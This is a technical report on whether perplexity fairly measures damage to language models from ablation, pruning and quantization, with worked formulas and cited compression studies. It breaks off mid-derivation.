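# Perplexity as a measure of damage to language models, and the losses of knowledge it misses

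## What perplexity measures and what counts as damage

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. A language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a text and gives a probability to each possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. Perplexity combines the probabilities the model gave to the actual pieces of a test text into a single number, and a lower number means better prediction. Researchers have long used it to compare models. They also use it to measure damage. After removing or disturbing part of a trained model, they measure perplexity again and treat the rise as the harm done. Some do this to learn what the part contributes, others to make a model smaller and cheaper to run without spoiling it.

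It is less clear whether the rise in perplexity is a fair measure of the harm. A model may lose the ability to recall facts from its training or to use facts given in its prompt, and perplexity, which is calculated from an average over ordinary text, may not rise in proportion to either loss. Judging whether it does requires knowing how perplexity is calculated, what researchers do to the models, and what counts as harm.

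### From tokens to perplexity

A language model reads and writes tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 200,000 entries. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. These probabilities sum to one, and even an absurd continuation has a probability above zero.

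To score a model, a researcher takes an existing text, feeds in the true tokens up to some position and notes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Which token the model ranked first does not matter. The log loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the noted probability, in units called nats. It is 0 for a probability of one, 0.69 for a half and 4.61 for a hundredth. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss. For a text of N tokens t₁ to t_N, the definition in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) comes to:

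PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

For a collection of documents, the sum runs over all of them and N is the total number of tokens, so long documents count for more than short ones.

Take the sentence "Rome is in Italy", with each word as one token, and suppose that a model gives the four words these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability, given the words before it | Log loss (nats) |
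|---|---|---|
| Rome | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| is | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| in | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Italy | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The four losses add up to 9.21 and average 2.30, so the perplexity is exp(2.30), or 10. Multiplying the four probabilities (0.0001), inverting the product (10,000) and taking the fourth root gives the same result. A model that spread its probability evenly over ten tokens at every position would also have a perplexity of 10, which is why *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) describes perplexity as an average "branch factor", the effective number of possible next words.

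Suppose an intervention halves the probability of "Italy" to 0.40 and leaves the rest unchanged. The average loss rises to 2.48 and perplexity to 11.9. Researchers usually report such a change relative to the intact model, as PPL(altered) / PPL(intact) − 1, which here is 19%.

### What the number depends on

A perplexity of 10 means little by itself, because perplexity depends first on the test text. The more the text resembles the training data, the lower the perplexity. Serrano and colleagues note that it can approach 1, the lowest possible value, if a powerful model has memorized long stretches of the test text.

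Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, because the average is per token and different tokenizers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) consider untrained models that give every token the same probability. The log loss of such a model is the logarithm of its vocabulary size, so its perplexity equals its vocabulary size. One model can therefore have a perplexity of 50,000 and another 200,000, though neither has learned anything. The common remedy is bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens. This doesn't fully remove the dependence on the tokenizer, since Schaeffer and Koyejo found that on English web text, the untrained models with the best bits per byte are those with a vocabulary of about 24,000.

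Perplexity also depends on context length, which is easier to overlook. Evaluators usually cut a long text into segments, so the first tokens of each segment have almost nothing before them. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large collection of training and test text, scored GPT-2 and GPT-3 this way and found lower perplexity on tokens late in a segment. *Parameter Golf* (2026), an account of a model-building challenge, shows how much the procedure matters. Scoring separate blocks of 1,024 tokens gives a token about 512 tokens of context on average, while a window that slides forward 64 tokens at a time gives each scored token 960. Switching to the sliding window lowered bits per byte by 0.032 without any change to the model, but required sixteen times as much computation.

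The evidence is mixed on whether such choices shift the perplexity of the intact and the altered model by the same amount. *RSQ* (2025), a paper on compressing models, offers some evidence that they do. It reports perplexity on WikiText, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, with contexts of 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, and the gaps between compression methods stayed fairly constant on three models. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Google's Gemma-2-2B to 6 bits and got a different result. The rounded model's perplexity was 4.0% above the original's when scored in separate blocks of 256 tokens, but below the original's when scored with a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. Duan used a different software version of the model for the second test, so context length may not fully explain the reversal, but the procedure evidently can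 determine whether a small change in perplexity is positive or negative.

The safe comparison is therefore between an altered model and its own intact version, using the same text, context length and scoring code. The interventions below don't change the tokenizer, so both versions use the same one.

### The parts that researchers remove or disturb

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token starts as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which a stack of layers updates. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process as a residual stream, in which every component reads the current vector and adds its output without overwriting what is there. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function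 turns the scores into probabilities.

An attention head moves information from earlier positions to later ones. From the vector at each position, it computes three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value. The dot product of the current position's query with an earlier position's key measures how well the two match. Scaling and a softmax turn these scores into weights that sum to one. The head uses the weights to compute a weighted sum of the values, passes the result through an output matrix, and writes it into the current position. Each layer has several heads with separate matrices, and the smallest GPT-2 has twelve heads per layer. Removing a head removes one of the ways earlier text can influence a prediction.

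Feed-forward neurons process each position separately. A neuron takes the dot product of the incoming vector with its input weights and passes the result through a non-linear function to get its activation. The activation scales the neuron's fixed output vector. The feed-forward block adds the sum of these scaled vectors to the residual stream, so removing a neuron removes one term from that sum. According to Barolo, feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters.

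A layer consists of a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward block, and current models have from a dozen to more than a hundred layers. Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so if a researcher removes a layer, the vector passes unchanged to the next one. The model still runs, but the later layers receive a vector unlike any they processed in training.

A weight is a single number in one of the matrices a language model computes with. SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, has 30 layers with seven matrices each, and about 135 million weights in total.

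### Ablation, pruning, quantization and weight edits

Ablation replaces a component's output while the model runs. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical implementation, in which the software multiplies each component's output by a switch set to one or zero at every token position. Setting the switch to zero removes the output and everything later layers would have computed from it. The learned weights don't change, so setting the switch back to one restores the model.

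The replacement need not be zero. Write a(x) for the component's output on input x, and ã(x) for what the researcher puts in its place. Following Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, the three common choices are:

- Zero ablation: ã(x) = 0
- Mean ablation: ã(x) = E[a(x′)], the average output over a set of reference inputs x′
- Resample ablation: ã(x) = a(x′), the output on one other input x′, drawn independently of x

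Zero ablation removes everything the component contributes. Mean ablation keeps its average contribution and removes only the part that varies with the input. Resample ablation inserts a value that the component does produce, but one that carries information about the wrong text, x′. Many researchers deliberately choose x′ to differ from x in the detail under study. Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which inserting a feed-forward output from a second prompt changes the model's prediction from "Italy" to "France". Zero has no special status inside the network, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, and the choice of replacement can change what an experiment seems to show about a component.

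Pruning permanently removes parts of a model. Magnitude pruning sets a chosen share of the weights, say 20%, to zero, starting with the smallest in absolute value. This share is called the sparsity. Structured pruning deletes whole heads, neurons or layers. Pruning a head is the same computation as zero-ablating it at every position, so in such cases researchers studying pruning and researchers studying ablation measure the same damage under different names.

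Quantization stores each number with fewer bits. The simplest version, round-to-nearest, which Duan used, lays a grid over the weights and moves each weight w to the closest grid point:

ŵ = s · round(w / s), with s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

Here b is the number of bits, and the maximum is over a group of weights that share one scale s. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7 and b is 4, the grid spacing s is 0.7 / 7 = 0.1. A weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, and a weight of 0.04 becomes 0. At 8 bits the spacing is about 0.0055, and the weights become 0.2315 and 0.0386. So quantization changes nearly every weight slightly, and at low precision it also sets some small weights to zero, as pruning does.

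Other edits overwrite chosen weights with new values. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) replaced the weights of each layer of SmolLM2-135M, one at a time, with the average of the two neighbouring layers' weights and measured the percentage rise in perplexity. It labelled a layer "redundant" if perplexity rose by less than 10% and "critical" if perplexity at least doubled. The test text was ten English sentences, on which the intact model had a perplexity of 22.60. With so little text, a few unusual tokens could move a layer from one class to another.

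Pruning, weight quantization and weight edits change the stored weights, and the changes last until someone restores the original weights. Ablation changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Some quantization methods also round activations as the model runs.

### What counts as damage

Every one of these interventions changes something. Functional damage is the loss, relative to the intact model, of the ability to do something specified, and it has no value until someone names the ability and a test for it. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, write it as a difference of two scores on the same task:

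damage = M(intact model) − M(altered model)

where M is a score such as the share of correct answers. They zeroed a handful of attention heads in a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The heads were ones that their analysis had linked to reasoning. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 30.0 to 26.6, and on the 2025 edition from 26.6 to 16.6. Since each edition has thirty problems, the first drop is worth a single problem and the second three. Zeroing the corresponding heads in a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family raised the 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3. Damage in this sense can be negative, and the same intervention can harm one ability and spare or even help another.

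Li and Janson measure a component's importance differently, by how far the altered model's predictions depart from those of the intact model, whether or not the intact model was right. The two measures disagree where the intact model makes mistakes. An ablation that corrects a wrong answer changes the model's predictions but improves its ability.

Three other changes are often used as proxies for functional damage. The first is a change in internal activity. Duan measured it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal vectors down into thousands of "features", many of which people can interpret. When Gemma-2-2B was rounded to 7 bits, 18.7% of the active features no longer closely followed their original pattern (a correlation of 0.9 or less), but perplexity improved by 5.6%. The change in features is a concern for anyone who wants to interpret the compressed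 model using features found in the original, but it does not establish that the model is less capable.

A change in output probabilities is one step closer to behaviour. Perplexity reflects it through the probability of the correct token at each position, while KL divergence compares the full set of probabilities before and after. The last step is a change in answers. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) divides the path from probabilities to answers into three stages: probabilities change, some of those changes make a different token the most likely, and some of the changed tokens change the final answer.

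Probabilities can change considerably before any answer changes. In the invented example above, "Italy" fell from 0.80 to 0.40 and may well still have been the model's first choice. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) measured this effect on a large scale in a model that answers questions about pictures. Rounding to 4 bits changed the numbers inside the network and also shifted the scores of the candidate answers, by 0.076 on the paper's main measure, compared with 0.009 at 8 bits. This measure tracks movement towards the scores the model gives when a stand-in replaces the picture. Its size and direction both vary with the stand-in, so the figures are useful only for comparing 4 bits with 8. Despite the larger shift, the 4-bit version gave a different answer to only 265 of 9,000 questions, about 3%.

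Changed answers are not by themselves functional damage. An answer that goes from right to wrong and another that goes from wrong to right cancel out in the score. That may be acceptable to someone who cares about overall accuracy but unacceptable to someone who needs the compressed model to reproduce each of the original's answers.

### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the prompt

The two abilities that matter most in the rest of this report can be told apart by asking a model in what year the Second Continental Congress signed the Declaration of Independence.

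If the prompt contains only the question, the model has to answer from parametric knowledge, the information it learned in training and stores in its weights. Serrano and colleagues use this fact as an example. Many different years would fluently complete a sentence about the signing, so a model that gives "1776" the highest probability must have learned something about history as well as grammar. The weights store the fact as a tendency for certain tokens to follow others, not as an entry that one could look up, which is partly why it is hard to say which component a fact "is in".

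If the prompt also includes a passage about the Congress that gives the date, the model can answer the same question from contextual knowledge, which is information supplied in the prompt. The date doesn't need to be stored in the model's weights, but the model does need working attention heads, because feed-forward neurons process each position separately and only attention can carry the date from the passage to the place where the answer begins. An intervention could in principle destroy the ability to recall the date from the weights or the ability to use the passage, and leave the other intact. A correct "1776" with the passage present doesn't show which ability survived, because a model that had the date stored in its weights would have given the same answer without using the passage.

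## Why researchers measure damage with perplexity

Researchers who have zeroed a few attention heads or pruned half the weights usually measure perplexity first, rather than testing recall and use of the prompt separately. *ROSE* (2026), a paper on pruning, calls perplexity "a widely adopted and stable metric", and *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) compares six pruning methods by perplexity at sparsities from 50% to 90%. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) reports low perplexity after the removal of whole layers and presents this as confirmation that its method preserves "generative performance".

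Researchers measure damage with perplexity because it needs no labels, takes little compute, is closely tied to what training minimizes, changes smoothly and has agreed with task scores in the past. These reasons are all at least partly true, but none of them shows that a model with low perplexity has kept a particular ability.

### From speech recognition to pruning

Frederick Jelinek, Robert Mercer, Lalit Bahl and James Baker introduced perplexity in 1977 to measure how difficult a speech recognition task was. A speech recognizer combines a language model with an acoustic model, which scores how well each candidate word fits the sound. If the language model has low perplexity, the acoustic model has fewer plausible candidates to distinguish, so the recognizer should make fewer errors. In 1992 Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues proposed a fixed collection of texts, the Brown Corpus, as a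 standard for measuring progress in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*. Their model needed 1.75 bits per character to encode the corpus.

By the late 1990s, speech researchers had seen many language models with much lower perplexity than a baseline but no matching improvement in word error rate, a measure of the recognizer's mistakes. Perplexity was an even worse guide to error rate across different tasks. In the table in ISIP's *Performance vs. Perplexity*, two tasks with perplexities of 60 and 12 both have an error rate of 4%. Conversational speech has a perplexity of 100 to 150 and an error rate of 30%, while a newspaper task has a higher perplexity, 200 to 250, but an error rate of 15%. According to the page, words that sound alike usually matter more than the number of candidates. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* describes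 a more favourable case, in which the logarithm of perplexity tracked the error rate closely across several language models on one dataset.

Pruning arrived at the same quantity by another route. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Yann LeCun and colleagues defined the importance of a weight as the increase in loss that would follow from removing it. To avoid testing every weight, they estimated the increase from the shape of the loss around the trained weights. Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Size*, set out the general form. If an intervention changes the weights by δw, the loss E changes by approximately:

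δE ≈ gᵀδw + ½ δwᵀHδw

Here g is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and H, the Hessian, is a matrix describing how quickly those slopes change. At the end of training the slopes are close to zero, so the first term is negligible. If one also ignores interactions between weights, removing a weight w_m raises the loss by about ½H_mm·w_m². A large weight can therefore be unimportant if the loss is nearly flat in its direction. A successor, Optimal Brain Surgeon, includes the interactions and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the missing one.

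SparseGPT and Wanda, two widely used pruning methods, work on one layer at a time. They estimate how much removing weights would change the layer's output on a small sample of text, called calibration data. SparseGPT uses the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula and updates the weights that remain. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the size of the input that reaches it, and removes the lowest scores first. A weight of 0.5 with an input of size 3 scores 1.5, so it is removed before a weight of 0.2 with an input of size 10, which scores 2. GPTQ applies the layer-by-layer approach to quantization, adjusting some weights to compensate for the rounding of others.

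None of these methods minimizes perplexity directly. Researchers measure it afterwards, usually on WikiText, to see whether the small changes in each layer have together damaged the model. Das and colleagues justify using it partly by citing earlier papers that did. That is a good reason, because a shared measure lets researchers compare methods, but it doesn't make the measure valid.

### No labels and little computation

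Measuring perplexity requires only text, because the correct prediction at each point is the token that comes next. Task tests can take far more work. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested compressed models on financial questions with free-form numerical answers. One language model judged the answers, another re-judged 3,000 of them, and one of the researchers then labelled 504 by hand to find out which judge was more reliable.

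Because perplexity needs no answer key, nobody decides which tokens matter. Perplexity on WikiText gives a comma the same weight as a date, and averaging can dilute a large loss on a few tokens or cancel it against gains elsewhere.

Perplexity is also quick to compute. The text already exists, so the model can score every token of a passage in one pass, whereas generating an answer takes a new pass for each token. This makes perplexity practical for checking hundreds of variants. Banaei, Bałazy and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Offline Compression*, recommend it as a preliminary check that takes little compute. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) used it as a filter. Magnitude pruning raised the perplexity of OPT-IML 30B from 10.56 to 246.42, and after several results of this kind the study dropped the method from its summarization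 tests.

Perplexity saves work by quickly ruling out models that are obviously broken. A good score is weaker evidence that a model still works, because the test is fast only because it feeds the model the true text at every step. The model never has to continue from its own mistakes, as it does when it writes an answer. *POP* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that after a pruning method removed 20% of Llama-2-7B, the model kept 98% of its accuracy on short science questions but only 35% of its performance on a test of writing small programs. No single figure for the damage could fit both results, though the need to write long answers may not fully explain the gap, since the two tests also differ in subject.

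### Perplexity and the training objective

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to lower its average log loss on a huge body of text. Everything the model learns at this stage either reduced that loss or was a by-product of learning something that did. On this view, a rise in perplexity measures how much of the training an intervention has undone.

The raw number doesn't make clear how much that is. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *The case for 4-bit precision*, favour perplexity but call the difficulty of interpreting it a serious drawback. Researchers who work with sparse autoencoders, the networks that break a model's internal vectors down into features, meet the problem all the time. They replace a vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and measure how much worse the model predicts text. A common way to report the result is the share of loss recovered:

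loss recovered = (L_zero − L_altered) / (L_zero − L_intact)

L_zero is the loss when the vector is set to zero. Suppose the loss is 2.0 nats for the intact model, 2.2 with the reconstruction and 12.0 with the vector zeroed. The loss recovered is then (12.0 − 2.2) / (12.0 − 2.0), or 98%, but perplexity has still risen by 22%, since exp(0.2) is about 1.22.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, explain why the percentage flatters. Setting the residual stream to zero ruins the model so thoroughly that even a very poor reconstruction recovers most of the difference. They propose asking instead how much computation it would take to train a model with the same loss as the altered one. The translation uses a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from training compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives it as:

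L(C) = aCᵇ + c

C is the compute, b is negative, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI fitted this curve to smaller models, none trained with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, to predict GPT-4's final loss. To translate damage, one reads the curve backwards and finds the compute C′ that would produce the altered model's loss:

C′/C = ((L_altered − c) / (L_intact − c))^(1/b)

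If b were −0.05, a 12% increase in the removable part of the loss would give 1.12⁻²⁰, or about 0.10, meaning the altered model would predict text as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. Gao and colleagues report that when they inserted their largest autoencoder into GPT-4, the loss also corresponded to 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, although the loss recovered was 98.2%.

The compute figure describes the loss more accurately, but it needs a set of smaller models trained in the same way, which few outsiders have. It can also lead readers to assume that two models with the same loss have the same abilities, which they may not. A model trained with a tenth of the compute stopped learning early, while an altered GPT-4 finished its training and was then damaged. The altered GPT-4 might keep rare facts that the smaller model never learned and lose an ability that the smaller model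 has.

The argument from training is also weaker when later training had other goals, such as following instructions or solving problems step by step. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports baseline perplexities on Wikipedia text of 9.75 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 34.57 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model of the same size and a related design. The last stage of training did not improve the reasoning model's ability to predict Wikipedia articles, so its perplexity on them is a questionable guide to how much an intervention has damaged it.

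### Smoothness and noise

Accuracy changes only when an answer flips from right to wrong or back, while perplexity reflects every change in the probability of a correct token. Accuracy is also noisier. On a test of 1,000 questions of which a model gets half right, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, which is more than the difference in accuracy between many compression methods. Perplexity varies less because it averages over far more tokens than a typical test has questions. Das and colleagues pruned half the weights of Llama-2-7B five times, each with a different random sample of calibration text, and got perplexities between 6.86 and 6.89.

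Dettmers and Zettlemoyer make this point by comparing number formats for quantization. Judged by perplexity, a format called quantile quantization was the best. Judged by accuracy, an ordinary floating-point format was sometimes better, which they attributed to noise in the accuracy scores. They may be right, but they assume that perplexity identified the better format. Repeating a measurement can show how noisy it is, but not whether it measures the right thing. The results would have looked the same if quantile quantization preserved average prediction better and the floating-point format preserved something that the tasks needed.

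### Agreement with task scores

The strongest evidence for using perplexity comes from Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, who ran more than 35,000 experiments on models from four families, with 19 million to 176 billion parameters, storing each weight in 3 to 16 bits. They compared perplexity on web text with average accuracy on four tests: predicting the last word of a passage, working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing a sensible continuation and choosing a sensible way to do an everyday task. The correlation was −0.94, where −1 would mean that accuracy fell in a straight line as perplexity rose. They concluded that perplexity is "sufficient and preferable" for evaluation.

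The figure pools small and large models. Small models have high perplexity and low accuracy, large ones the reverse, and this alone produces a strong correlation. Someone who has pruned a single model wants to know something else, namely whether the copy with the lower perplexity is also the more capable copy. The following invented numbers show that the two questions can have opposite answers:

| Model | Copy A: perplexity, accuracy | Copy B: perplexity, accuracy |
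|---|---|---|
| Small | 30.0, 40% | 30.5, 41% |
| Medium | 15.0, 55% | 15.5, 56% |
| Large | 8.0, 70% | 8.5, 71% |

The correlation across all six copies is −0.98, yet within each model, the copy with the higher perplexity is more accurate. A pooled correlation of −0.94 therefore can't rule out the same reversal in Dettmers and Zettlemoyer's data, though nothing suggests it occurred there, and some of their models did collapse on the tests at 3 bits.

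Comparisons among altered copies of one model are more relevant, but they give weaker support. Banaei and colleagues compressed the weight matrices of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, to a third, a tenth and a twenty-fifth of their size. They then trained the compressed copies further on two tasks, and "in most cases" the copy with the lowest perplexity before this training scored best. Since the training could have repaired some of the damage, the result is more evidence of how good a starting point each copy was than of what compression had removed.

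Das and colleagues pruned half the weights of Llama-2-13B with three methods. Perplexity was 5.88 with their own method, 5.97 with Wanda and 6.03 with SparseGPT. Average accuracy on six tests followed the same order, at 67.74%, 67.62% and 67.54%. On one of the six, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the order was reversed, from 80.89% for their method to 81.25% for SparseGPT. These gaps are so small that noise could account for either ordering. Das and colleagues acknowledge that better perplexity did not bring a consistent advantage on individual tasks, which matters to anyone who cares about one ability rather than an average.

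### When a few units bring down a model

Perplexity and task scores agree best when an intervention has wrecked the model. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few of the numbers inside a model are thousands of times larger than the rest. For a short input, a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B holds about 40,000 numbers with a median size of 0.2, and up to four of them are massive, the largest around 2,000. They sit on the first token and on the first full stop or line break, and hardly vary with the input. (Massive values in attention queries and keys, the subject of *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (2025), are a different phenomenon.)

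When Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations to zero, perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, no better than guessing. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their averages also did no harm, leaving perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. The model evidently depends on the presence of these activations but not on their variation, so zero ablation and mean ablation give opposite results. In both cases, perplexity and accuracy lead to the same conclusion.

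In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced such activations to individual weights. Llama-7B has one "super weight", in the matrix that writes a feed-forward block's output into the residual stream. Setting it to zero raised WikiText perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211 and lowered average accuracy from 70.1% to 35.1%. Removing 7,000 other very large weights instead raised perplexity only to 6.08 and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Without the super weight, probability shifts from meaningful words to punctuation and words like "the". Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, while the altered model's most likely next word was "the", at 9%.

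The size of the explosion is a poor guide to what remains, however. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on other models:

| Model | WikiText perplexity | Accuracy on easy science questions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |

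Guessing among four answers would score about 25%. OLMo-7B kept most of its accuracy even though its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, while Phi-3-mini lost most of its accuracy after a much smaller rise. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer write sensible text may still give the right answer a higher probability than the other three fixed options. They also removed the largest weights from the same kind of matrix in five other models, without checking for the activation spikes that mark a super weight. Neither perplexity nor accuracy changed noticeably.

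Qin and colleagues searched for the smallest set of neurons whose removal breaks a model. They added random noise to the model's input, ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed, and masked them in that order until perplexity on a short passage had risen at least tenfold. In 21 models, between 3 and 45 neurons were enough. The largest rise was in Gemma-7B, where masking three neurons raised perplexity from 9.98 to 6 × 10²¹. In their abstract, they report a rise of this scale for a model with 72 billion parameters, but in their detailed results that model's perplexity rose from 10.23 to 22,400.

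Qin and colleagues chose the neurons by their effect on perplexity, so the independent evidence of damage is the task results, not the enormous rise in perplexity. After the masking, three models of about 70 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks, including tests of science, programming and factual recall. Some of the tests are multiple-choice, where guessing would earn points, so the models had evidently stopped producing usable answers. Their zero on the factual test therefore can't show whether the facts are gone from the weights or the models merely can't express them.

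These experiments also show that perplexity doesn't always change smoothly as an intervention grows. It varies smoothly with the model's probabilities, but those probabilities can jump. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started with a perplexity of 13.5. Masking any three of four critical neurons raised it to between 15 and 30, and masking all four raised it to 386,563.

Total collapse is easy for a measure to detect, because nearly every ability fails at once in a collapsed model. Most pruning and quantization methods try to limit the rise in perplexity to somewhere between a few per cent and a few tens of per cent. In that range, some abilities may get worse while others don't.

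### Compressed models on financial tasks

Ye and colleagues compressed the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B in six ways. Round-to-nearest (RTN), GPTQ and AWQ stored the weights in 4 bits. AWQ also rescales weights before rounding to protect the important ones. SmoothQuant stored both weights and activations in 8 bits. SparseGPT removed half of all weights, and Wanda removed four out of every eight. Methods that needed calibration text used WikiText.

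In six of the ten tasks, the model classifies text, for instance by choosing whether a sentence about a company is positive or whether a central bank's statement leans towards higher interest rates. The paper calls the other four tasks numerical question answering. One uses multiple-choice questions from a financial analysts' exam. The other three require the model to find figures in reports and tables and usually to calculate with them.

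Every version answered the same test examples with the same prompts, so Ye and colleagues could compare the answers in pairs, which is more sensitive than comparing two overall scores. For tasks scored by accuracy, they counted the questions that only the intact model got right and those that only the compressed model got right. If compression made no difference, the two counts should be about equal, and the McNemar test gives the probability that chance alone would produce an imbalance at least as large as the one observed. For the classification tasks, which used a different score, they repeatedly resampled the paired answers.

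The table gives the results, with losses in percentage points. The intact model's averages were 65.4 for classification and 62.7 for numerical questions. The classification average excludes a stock-movement prediction task, on which every version scored close to chance.

| Version | WikiText perplexity | Rise | Classification loss | Numerical loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 7.22 | | | |
| SmoothQuant | 7.33 | 2% | −0.2 | 0.8 |
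| GPTQ | 7.49 | 4% | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ | 7.62 | 6% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| RTN | 7.96 | 10% | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT | 9.57 | 33% | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda | 18.17 | 152% | 18.9 | 40.8 |

For classification, ranking the methods by perplexity gives the same order as ranking them by average loss. The rankings differ for numerical questions, where GPTQ has the second-best perplexity but a larger average loss than AWQ or RTN.

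Perplexity puts thirteen of the fifteen possible pairs of methods in the right order, so it misranks them only modestly. One of the two misordered pairs, GPTQ and RTN, differs by only 0.4 points on numerical questions, so the evidence of misranking comes mainly from the other, GPTQ and AWQ. GPTQ did worse than AWQ on all four numerical tests, by 8.9 points on one of them, although the significance tests compared each method only with the intact model. The misranking may also be specific to this set-up. GPTQ adjusted its weights to reproduce the model's behaviour on WikiText, which may have favoured it on perplexity because the perplexity test used other text from WikiText. AWQ used the calibration text only to set scaling factors.

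The more serious difficulty is that a given rise in perplexity doesn't correspond to a fixed loss in task performance. GPTQ raised perplexity by 4% and lost 5.5 points on numerical questions, while AWQ raised it by 6% and lost only 1.7. The order of the methods on individual classification tasks can also differ from their order on average. On yes-or-no questions about gold-market headlines, SparseGPT's score fell from 67.9 to 23.7, while Wanda scored 41.9 with almost twice the perplexity.

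When the model pruned with Wanda lost 40.8 points, its perplexity also rose to 18.17, two and a half times its original value. In the pruning results from the LLM-KICK benchmark, by contrast, perplexity hardly changed while performance on knowledge-intensive tasks fell. A perplexity of 18.17 would have led anyone to suspect serious damage, but it could not have shown them that the model had lost 65% of its numerical score and 29% of its classification score. Part of the numerical loss came from answers that ran on until they reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. The most heavily damaged pruned version did this on about 45% of questions, usually in repetitive or wandering text, whereas intact models typically did so on fewer than 4%.

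The damage was uneven in more than one model. After pruning with SparseGPT, Qwen3-8B lost 3.5 points on classification and 21.5 on numerical questions, while Llama-3.1-70B lost only 1.0 and 5.3. Ye and colleagues compared the rankings by perplexity and by task loss only for Llama-3.1-8B, so we don't know whether the same mismatch would appear in other models.

They also pruned and quantized the models using financial tasks instead of WikiText as calibration text. For Llama-3.1-8B, this recovered 8.6 of the 18.3 numerical points lost to SparseGPT and 8.1 of the 40.8 lost to Wanda. Switching to C4, a collection of general web text, brought no consistent gain. The damage to an ability therefore depends partly on the calibration text, even when the method and sparsity stay the same.

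Finally, Ye and colleagues sorted by hand 1,131 errors that GPTQ and SparseGPT had introduced on two of the numerical tests. About two-thirds were errors of reasoning or arithmetic. Only 121, or 11%, were extraction errors, in which the model took the wrong figure from the material in the prompt.

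## How an average over tokens can hide or exaggerate damage

On the financial tasks, GPTQ raised the model's perplexity less than AWQ did but caused it to lose more correct answers to numerical questions. This can happen because perplexity on a given text depends only on the sum of the log losses, and very different sets of losses can have the same sum. Averaging can dilute damage on a few tokens or offset it with gains elsewhere. The average also depends on how confident the model is, so it can rise a good deal while the model's answers stay the same.

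### Dilution

Suppose an intact model has a mean log loss of 2.00 nats, and therefore a perplexity of 7.39, on a test text of 10,000 tokens. Fifty of the tokens complete a fact, such as the year in a sentence about a treaty, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.80. An intervention lowers that probability to 0.01 and changes nothing else.

The loss on each of the fifty tokens rises by ln(0.80/0.01) = 4.38 nats. The total loss rises by 219 nats, or 0.022 nats per token averaged over the whole text. Perplexity rises from 7.39 to exp(2.022), or about 7.55. The model has lost every fact in the text, and perplexity has risen by 2.2%, about as much as it did under SmoothQuant, the mildest method in the financial tests.

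In general, if a share f of the tokens each lose Δ nats and the rest don't change,

PPL(altered) / PPL(intact) = exp(f · Δ)

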